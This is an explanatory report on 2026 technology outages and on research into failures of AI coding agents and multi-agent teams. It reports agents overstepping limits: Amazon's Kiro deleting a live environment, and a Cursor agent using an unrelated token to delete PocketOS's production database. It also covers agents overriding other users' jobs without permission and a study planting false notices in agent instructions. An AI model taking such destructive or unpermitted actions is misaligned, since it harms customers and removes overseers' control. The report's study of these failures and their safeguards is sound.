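On Friday, November 13, while Microsoft was still recovering, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, ordered a nationwide ground stop, holding departing aircraft at their airports. The stop lasted more than four hours and delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to Konkel's *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (2026). PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) reports that it was the first nationwide stop since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

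More disruptions followed on Monday. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, collected the explanations that each organization had given.

| Date | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365 | A months-old bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
| November 13 | US ground stop | A flood of network traffic destabilized old equipment |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase banking services | An internal software bug |
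| November 16 | United Airlines departures | A technology problem |

By November 18 the government had traced the ground stop to work to replace old copper wires with fiber. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a network problem that overwhelmed legacy equipment and set off a cascade. Officials had found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link to Microsoft's outage. This account is too brief to show whether several failures interacted unexpectedly or one botched replacement had predictable effects.

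The FAA could stop new flights from entering the system while staff worked on the fault, because aircraft on the ground can wait. The ground stop was a buffer that caused long delays but avoided a possible danger in the air. Microsoft had no such option. Its users kept trying to connect, and their waiting requests overwhelmed each server that came back.

Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. The week was unusual for the number of people affected, and one failure at a company as large as Microsoft can account for much of that.

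Several outages can also fall in the same week by chance. If major outages occur independently, at an average of five every 30 days, about 11 percent of weeks, or roughly six a year, will have three or more.

### The dispute over AI's part

Many people blamed AI anyway. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. VandeHei and Allen thought the most likely explanation was a "first true wave of unintended consequences" from powerful AI. But their list of causes is much broader and includes the replacement of the FAA's copper wires, which can be explained without AI.

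VandeHei and Allen's better argument is that AI can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and engineers who hurry to patch a flaw before attackers use it may break something else. They cite a Washington Sun report that bank executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that rushed patches had contributed to some of the week's outages. If so, AI added to the outages by shortening the time for testing, even where people wrote the patches.

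This explanation doesn't fit the Microsoft outage well. The defect did arrive in a fix, but Microsoft had released that fix over several weeks, and a rushed repair in November can't explain a fault from July. Microsoft denied on November 13 that AI agents were responsible, before it had published a cause. The denial covered only agents, so another kind of AI tool could still have helped write the July update. Even so, that wouldn't explain why the regional barriers failed.

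Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures were "a decades-old phenomenon." The security technologist Bruce Schneier said people were looking for a shared cause because humans tend to see patterns in coincidences. Others suspected that Microsoft's recent layoffs had played a part (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft's Historic 365 Outage Nears 24 Hours After Deep Workforce Cuts*). Fewer staff could mean less slack during an emergency, but Lamanna attributed the slow recovery to waiting traffic.

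David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organizations are pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper without enough attention to how they might fail: "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests." His argument doesn't depend on AI having caused any of the outages, though AI could add to this pressure by producing code faster than people can review it. Amazon's experience with coding agents illustrates that problem better than Microsoft's outage does. Microsoft's outage supports Woods in part, because the load tests left out newer hardware and the regional barriers didn't hold. Those are signs of inadequate safeguards, but Woods claims that organizations are removing safeguards they used to have. Showing that Microsoft did so would require comparing these tests with how it tested its gateways in earlier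 years.

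## AI coding agents and approval steps at Amazon, 2025–2026

At many software companies, a second engineer has to approve a change before it reaches customers. Coding agents, which write, edit and run software on an engineer's behalf, can weaken this check. An agent may act without anyone else's approval, as reportedly happened at Amazon in December 2025. Agents may also produce more changes than reviewers have time to read, a problem that researchers have measured at another company.

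### The December 2025 deletion

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The interruption to the service lasted 13 hours.

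Amazon replied that the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI," and told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. In its published reply, Amazon didn't say how long the event lasted or address the reported decision to delete the environment.

Cloud systems typically allow or deny an action based on the role behind the request, a set of permissions attached to an account. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions. Amazon acknowledged that this engineer's permissions were broader than expected. A change like this would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineer didn't need that approval, so the system allowed Kiro's deletion as if the engineer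 had ordered it.

By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but the engineer running the agent answers the request, so it does not replace review by a second person. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention," which suggests that nobody was approving each step.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a live service in order to repair it. That hesitation is an unplanned buffer. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive changes.

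The harm was small because customers can usually wait a day to see what they have spent. Amazon says nobody contacted it about the interruption. By Perrow's definition, this was a component failure accident, because deleting a service's environment predictably stops the service. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which restored the missing buffer.

The senior employee described two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable." The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false."

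### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. The longest, on March 5, lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out or see their account details and product prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting on March 10 to examine what had gone wrong.

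The Financial Times and CNBC saw internal documents for the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times also reported a new approval rule, which The Decoder describes as making senior engineers screen AI-assisted code. Amazon published a correction.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | A document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was gone before the meeting | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
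| Did Amazon add approvals? | Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | There are no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| Was the meeting unusual? | Treadwell told staff that the site's availability had not been good and presented the meeting as a "deep dive" | It was a routine weekly review |

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Amazon's correction covers outages from a single week, while the document reportedly described a trend over several months. Amazon's denial of new approval requirements concerns engineers who work with AI tools, so it may still have tightened the rules for everyone. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary program of this general kind. According to CNBC, Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled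 friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. The deletion of the reference is weak evidence either way, because someone could have removed it for being wrong or for being embarrassing.

Amazon says that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread too far. The company describes the cause as unrelated to AI, presumably because a person acted on the advice and the systems failed to contain the result. But the tool may have made the mistake harder to notice. An engineer who opened the wiki page might have seen an old date or the name of a retired system, and a confidently worded summary can leave out such clues. A reviewer who checked the change by asking the same tool could have received the same bad advice.

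Amazon had also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Layoffs can remove slack, but the reports don't show that the people who left would have caught these errors.

### The October 2026 guideline

On October 27, 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers about a revised description of their role. Terkowitz (2026) introduces the memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In the memo, Amazon tells engineers to learn to use AI as soon as possible but says the company should judge them by long-term outcomes. Some teams had instead measured AI adoption, the number of code changes, or the use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Amazon calls these metrics "deeply flawed" but adds that they correlate well with the results that matter.

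*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon had already shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing," or using AI to raise one's usage figures. The memo tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, this is "a finding, not a failing." But *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the memo also recommends watching the lowest tenth of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. An engineer who has good reasons to keep agents away from a fragile system could fall in that group.

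The choice of metric affects safety because an engineer rewarded for making more changes will submit more of them, and someone has to review each one. In the talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, which draws on a pilot with 50 teams, AWS engineer Liguori (2026) explains that faster coding shifts the bottleneck toward review and decisions.

### Review as slack

The approval step is a buffer and reviewers' time is a form of slack, but the buffer works only if reviewers have enough time to find faults.

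In an invented example, a team has 40 hours a week for review. Five percent of changes contain a serious fault, and each minute of review adds two percentage points to the chance of finding it.

| Changes a week | Minutes per change | Serious faults | Chance of finding each | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 160 | 15 | 8 | 30% | 5.6 |
| 240 | 10 | 12 | 20% | 9.6 |

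The reviewers find 2.4 faults a week in every row, so every additional fault goes undetected. Three times as many changes produce six times as many undetected faults. In practice, reviewers probably find more faults in the first few minutes of a review than in the last few, which would make the increase less steep.

If the team insisted on 30 minutes for every change, 160 changes a week would add 80 a week to its backlog, and after ten weeks a new change would wait ten weeks for review. Keeping up with 240 changes a week would take 120 hours of review a week instead of 40. A company short of reviewers therefore has to accept delays or shallower reviews unless it slows its agents or finds another way to check their work.

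### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software firm that faced this choice. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

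Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that adopting and continuing to use AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI.

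The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, so by these percentages reviewers commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but roughly nine times as many received no human review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so a careful review would have taken longer.

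The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, although the invented example suggests that a larger share of bad changes would get through. AI-written code may have contained fewer faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. Reversals may also be a poor measure of faults, because engineers often repair a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

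He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they had no data on outages. Even if the failure rate per change stayed constant, a company making three times as many changes would have more failures, and the same engineers might have to deal with them.

Google's 2025 DORA report, *State of AI-assisted software development*, is less favorable. Its survey of software professionals linked greater use of AI to faster but less stable delivery, meaning that releases more often needed urgent repair. This conflicts with the steady rate of reversals in He and colleagues' study, though urgent repairs include fixes that don't reverse a change. The survey covers many organizations but relies on what people report, while He and colleagues had detailed records from one company with generous AI budgets.

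He and colleagues also found that the added pull requests were mostly real work, such as features and bug fixes, but they didn't measure how much customers valued it. If much of the extra code matters little to customers, a company could limit changes to the number its reviewers can handle and lose little.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account the next day. As Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells it, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The deletion took nine seconds and happened in four steps:

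1. While working in a test environment, the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions.
3. The agent sent the command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held live customer data.
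4. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too.

Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database* (Abdelwahab), quotes the same command. The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This account is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact whether or not it is accurate.

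Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick for a person but about ten minutes too late. PocketOS could fall back on an older backup, but it was three months out of date. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that it had been restored by April 30.

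This was closer to a normal accident than Kiro's deletion was. An overly powerful token, a stray file, an agent's wrong guess and badly placed backups combined in a way PocketOS had not foreseen. Storing backups beside the data they protect is also an example of what Perrow calls proximity, like the oil tank next to the pump room on the Dauntless Colocotronis. But Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so a careful customer could have kept a recent copy elsewhere. Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway and says less about keeping a separate copy.

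### When approval becomes a formality

One response to these incidents is to require a person's approval more often. The argument against this is that people stop reading approval requests when almost all of them are harmless.

Suppose an agent asks an engineer for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would do serious harm. The engineer will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds and approving it by reflex takes two, careful reading adds about 47 minutes a day and usually changes nothing. An engineer under pressure to finish other work will be tempted to stop reading.

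Consistent with this argument, He and colleagues found that as the workload grew, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. But a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. AI-written changes also received about 9 percent more human comments than the same developer's other changes of similar size that month, so reviewers were still paying attention to them.

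Approval could be more meaningful if agents asked for it less often. If only one request in 100 involves something irreversible, such as deleting data, the engineer in the example could review one request a day instead of 100. Crane proposes that irreversible actions require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a person's reply by email or text message. He and his colleagues recommend that companies keep track of the code that no person reads and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

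Other safeguards don't depend on anyone paying attention. Crane wants access tokens that work only for a specified task and environment, and backups stored separately from the original data. PocketOS had instructed its agent not to take destructive actions unless asked, but a written instruction can't block a command. A token limited to managing web domains would have made the deletion impossible.

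A delay can also make a mistake reversible. After the accident, Railway changed its system so that data deleted through its programming interface can be recovered for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. With this delay, Crane's ten-minute response would have left nearly two days to recover the data.

Automated AI review saves more human time than these fixed rules, but it is a less independent check if the same model also wrote the change. Fixed rules don't share the model's weaknesses in spotting errors, but people have to set them up correctly and apply them everywhere. For example, Kiro was able to act without the second approval that AWS normally required. Railway's website already had the 48-hour delay before the PocketOS accident, but the interface the agent used did not.

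## Experiments on errors passing between AI agents

The coding agents that deleted data at Amazon and PocketOS each worked alone. When agents work in a team, one agent can make a wrong statement and the next can build on it. Several research groups have recently measured how far such errors spread.

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when an error keeps spreading. Suppose each wrong statement leads *m* further agents, on average, to adopt it without correcting it, and each of them passes it on in the same way. If *m* is below 1, the expected number of agents that hold the error, counting the first, is

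1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

If *m* is above 1, the sum grows without limit and the error can spread through the whole group, much as the booksellers' prices kept rising with a loop gain above 1.

When three agents read each statement and each accepts it with probability 0.4, *m* is 1.2. A check that catches half of the errors before anyone reads them lowers *m* to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5. A check that catches only a fifth still brings *m* below 1, to 0.96, but the expected total is then 25. An error can also die out by chance when *m* is above 1. At 1.2, this happens about 56 percent of the time because the first few readers happen to reject the error, so a vulnerable team can easily pass a single test.

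The model assumes that readers decide independently. Agents built on the same AI model may all accept an error or all reject it, which makes both a quick recovery and a complete failure more likely.

### Tracing a planted error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in agent teams built with six popular software frameworks and recorded which agents relied on it at each step. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

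| Arrangement | Frameworks | How the error spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, in which each agent hands its work to the next | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent after another |
| Hub, in which a central agent directs the others | LangGraph, CrewAI | A sudden jump once the hub accepted it |
| Mesh, in which agents broadcast to one another | AutoGen, CAMEL | Almost everywhere within three steps |

In five of the six frameworks, errors spread to every agent, and making one agent a reviewer didn't reliably prevent this. In the hub arrangements, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7 percent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI.

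These rates probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes, because language models learn to follow their instructions. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether they reached the team's final product. A bare claim rarely did, except in one set of MetaGPT tests, where it got through 46.7 percent of the time. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or an emergency security patch, it got through at least 76 percent of the time in every framework but CrewAI, and often every time. In CrewAI it got through in between 32 and 52 percent of tests, far less often than in LangGraph, which has the same hub arrangement. The presentation of the error and the details of the software therefore mattered, as well as the shape of the network. Outdated company documents, like the wiki behind the bad advice at Amazon, can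 seem just as authoritative without any attacker.

Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for an error to grow while few agents hold it:

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance per round that an agent accepts the error from a single infected agent whose messages it reads, and δ is the chance per round that an infected agent drops the error. The network determines ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. It is roughly the number of agents that each one hears from, with extra weight for well-connected agents. If six agents all read one another, ρ is 5. If a hub exchanges messages with five workers who don't read one another, ρ is the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

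An infected agent keeps repeating the error for 1 ÷ δ rounds on average, so βρ ÷ δ corresponds to *m* in the simple model. When Xie and colleagues fitted their equations to the experiments, δ never exceeded 0.025, so an agent would typically keep repeating an error for 40 rounds or more. With so little correction, almost any network in which messages circulate satisfies the condition. A strictly one-way chain does not satisfy it, because no message comes back and ρ is therefore zero, but an error can still travel the whole length of the chain. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic and not a calibrated prediction of risk.

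The researchers also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. In one test, the affected work rose from 1.0 rounds when they intervened at step two to 3.9 rounds at step six. This shows that a delay leaves more to undo, as it would with almost any error, but not that agents resist correction more strongly.

The proposed defense screens every message before delivery. It splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It blocks claims that contradict the record and sends them back for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either forwards uncertain claims with a warning or checks them against outside evidence.

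| Defense | Final product free of the error | Product also usable | Time per usable, error-free product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 92 seconds |
| Claim screening, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 150 seconds |
| Claim screening, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 218 seconds |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 seconds |

AGrail kept many errors out mainly by stopping the work. Claim screening let the work continue, but the strictest setting used about four and a half times as many tokens as self-review for each usable, error-free product. Blocking was essential, since only 3.1 percent of products were free of the error when the researchers left detection on but turned blocking off, compared with 2.2 percent with no defense.

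The screening used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company's own records might lack the relevant fact or contain the error. If a false claim entered the record of confirmed claims, the software would block true claims that contradicted it. The main tests compare frameworks rather than models of different strengths, so they can't show whether better agents would resist the planted claims.

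### When later agents correct mistakes

Mistakes that agents make on their own can shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) gave 500 chains of two or three agents questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new version of the answer. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B.

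In the three-agent chains, a 0-to-1 score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 percent of them, weakened 19.4 percent, left 21.3 percent unchanged and made 7.3 percent worse. It deleted most of the others. About half of the wrong claims therefore survived each handover in some form. Since a chain has only one next reader, this corresponds to an *m* of roughly 0.5.

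Agents corrected claims more often at the second handover (38.6 percent) than at the first (31.8 percent). Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.26 or 0.27, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, although GPT-5.3 is much newer. Unsupported claims were more common in answers that had drifted from the original question.

Revision explains only part of the improvement. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's matches the average for third agents. Evidently GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama last, so some of the drop in scores came from changing models. Revision still seems to have helped, because GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when last.

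Factual accuracy in the chains also fell from 78.9 to 76.9 percent, partly because agents removed or spoiled correct claims. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues describe further runs with planted errors and longer chains but give no separate results for them, so their work doesn't directly contradict that of Xie and colleagues. Agents told to improve a draft can be good at finding its mistakes and still obey a false notice in their instructions.

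### What central checking changes

A coordinator can check each agent's work before other agents use it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from three companies, the most capable being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally coordinated teams. According to its latest version, these figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. The effect on the results is far smaller.

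| Arrangement | Error amplification in the run records | Average success | Failed tasks, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of failures between about 1.1 and 1.3. By either measure, a company that expected independent agents to produce 17 times as many failures would greatly overestimate the number.

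The experiment also uses "independent" in an unusual sense, for agents that worked separately and whose answers the software joined without comparing them. When NORAD received its false missile alarm, the satellites and radars were useful because staff compared their data with the faulty channel. The experiment shows that separate agents are of little use without such a comparison, not that independent checks fail.

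Teams whose members checked one another, directly or through a coordinator, made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than single agents. In financial analysis, using a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent because agents could examine company filings, news and operations in parallel. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depended on the one before, using such a team lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. The agents spent their effort dividing up a job that one agent could do in three steps. Across all tasks and team designs, using a team instead of a single agent lowered the success rate by an average of 0.3 percent.

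More capable models did better in every arrangement, but using a team generally stopped improving results once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same computing budget, which left each agent in a team with less computing than an agent working alone. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from teams of agents.

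### Groups that agree too early

Discussion doesn't always expose a mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyzed 3,211 debates between AI agents that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer. The agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from a small Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers sorted the failures into six kinds:

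- faulty reasoning or a misunderstanding of the task;
- poor communication;
- premature or unstable agreement;
- failure to correct a mistake;
- poor coordination;
- misuse of tools or evidence.

Most mistakes did not keep a debate from reaching the right answer. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2 percent contained at least one error, and reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of successful and failed debates alike. But agents stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. Some of this difference is true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it. The equal rate of reasoning errors is better evidence that the outcome depended on what happened after the first mistake.

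Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result after they had agreed prematurely.

Access to documents helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that required several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the larger groups more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. Assigning roles or a hierarchy didn't reduce failures overall, and the choice of model didn't significantly change how often agents agreed too early or ignored corrections. However, all of these models were weaker than the best ones of 2026.

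### Problems that no agent treats as its own

A team of agents can also do harm even when none of them passes on a false statement. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had warned that agents trained to behave well individually may still act badly as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to the stronger Mythos Preview.

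In one task, either a single agent or a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager who divided up the work and eight coders who each wrote one part. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals in the final test, because 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

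The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 35 with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A stronger model therefore didn't reliably make a safer team, and a small gap on one task didn't predict a small gap on the other.

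Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, so they found fewer of the missed cases. Team agents that did find the problem were also less likely to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's job. In the sepsis task, these differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. They explained much less in the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

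An agent is often right to stay within its assigned task. PocketOS lost its database because an agent went looking for a way to fix something outside its task. A team therefore needs one member whose task includes the whole system. The researchers tested this change and several others on the sepsis teams. The table shows how much each change increased the share of cases caught, on average across models.

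| Change to the ordinary team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24.1 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Have the manager write a safety specification | 15.2 |
| Make one coder responsible for safety | 26.4 |
| Add both the specification and the safety lead | 31.8 |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. The specification seems to have made the coders' own decisions more cautious, but it didn't lead to more testing. Review by the manager, other coders or special reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In a third set of tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought Opus 4.1 teams above the level of a single agent.

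The team needs a lead agent with authority over the whole program, but the more the other agents rely on it, the more damage its mistakes can do. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, an error in the hub reached every agent.

### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

The coders had a common goal, but when each agent serves a different person, reasonable requests can conflict. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios with four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget for researchers, a queue for software releases, a clinic's calendar, and a group food order or booking. They compared teams in which each person had their own agent to a single coordinator that served everyone. They tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting.

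| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software releases: value released, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

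Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, but in two of the three settings its teams fell at least as far short of a coordinator as Sonnet 5's did. In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication, and coordinators honored it about twice as often as teams did.

In the research setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen, only 10 percent did. Agents built on GPT-5.6 and Qwen stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a company that measured only the group's output would reward agents for overriding other users.

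In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When callers supplied the facts in pieces, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. More communication didn't solve this. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time when their agents could not send messages and relied on shared patient notes and the calendar, compared with 69.5 percent on the same runs when they could.

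Group orders often failed because an agent checked out too soon. The agent placing the order had been sent the person's request in at least 94 percent of team runs, but had it in view at checkout in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues added a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, which is a small buffer in Perrow's sense. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73.1 percent succeeded with the rule, compared with 45.5 percent without any change and 47.4 percent when only a lead agent could check out.

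A lead did help in the research setting, where nobody was setting priorities. In teams of four or eight, a lead that ranked jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised success to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 teams and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5 teams, and both did better than their coordinators. These remedies assume that someone can give every agent the same instructions, but agents from different companies that share a booking system may have no common manager.

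Agents with the same information and the same goal can still interfere with one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to choose between two services without seeing the others' choices. One service could complete six more jobs and the other two. After learning that the larger service was working, all nine sometimes chose it, which left three jobs undone and the smaller service idle. If each agent had instead chosen the larger service with a probability of 81 percent, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Giving every agent better information doesn't help if they all respond to it identically, so AI traders that use the same model could also crowd into the same trades.

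### From short tests to working teams

Most of these experiments used short, artificial tasks. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a team needed only a few minutes to produce a usable result. At a company, an error can sit in a document for months before an agent reads it. That gives people more time to find the error, but it also lets more work come to depend on it. Longer experiments are expensive; running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens.

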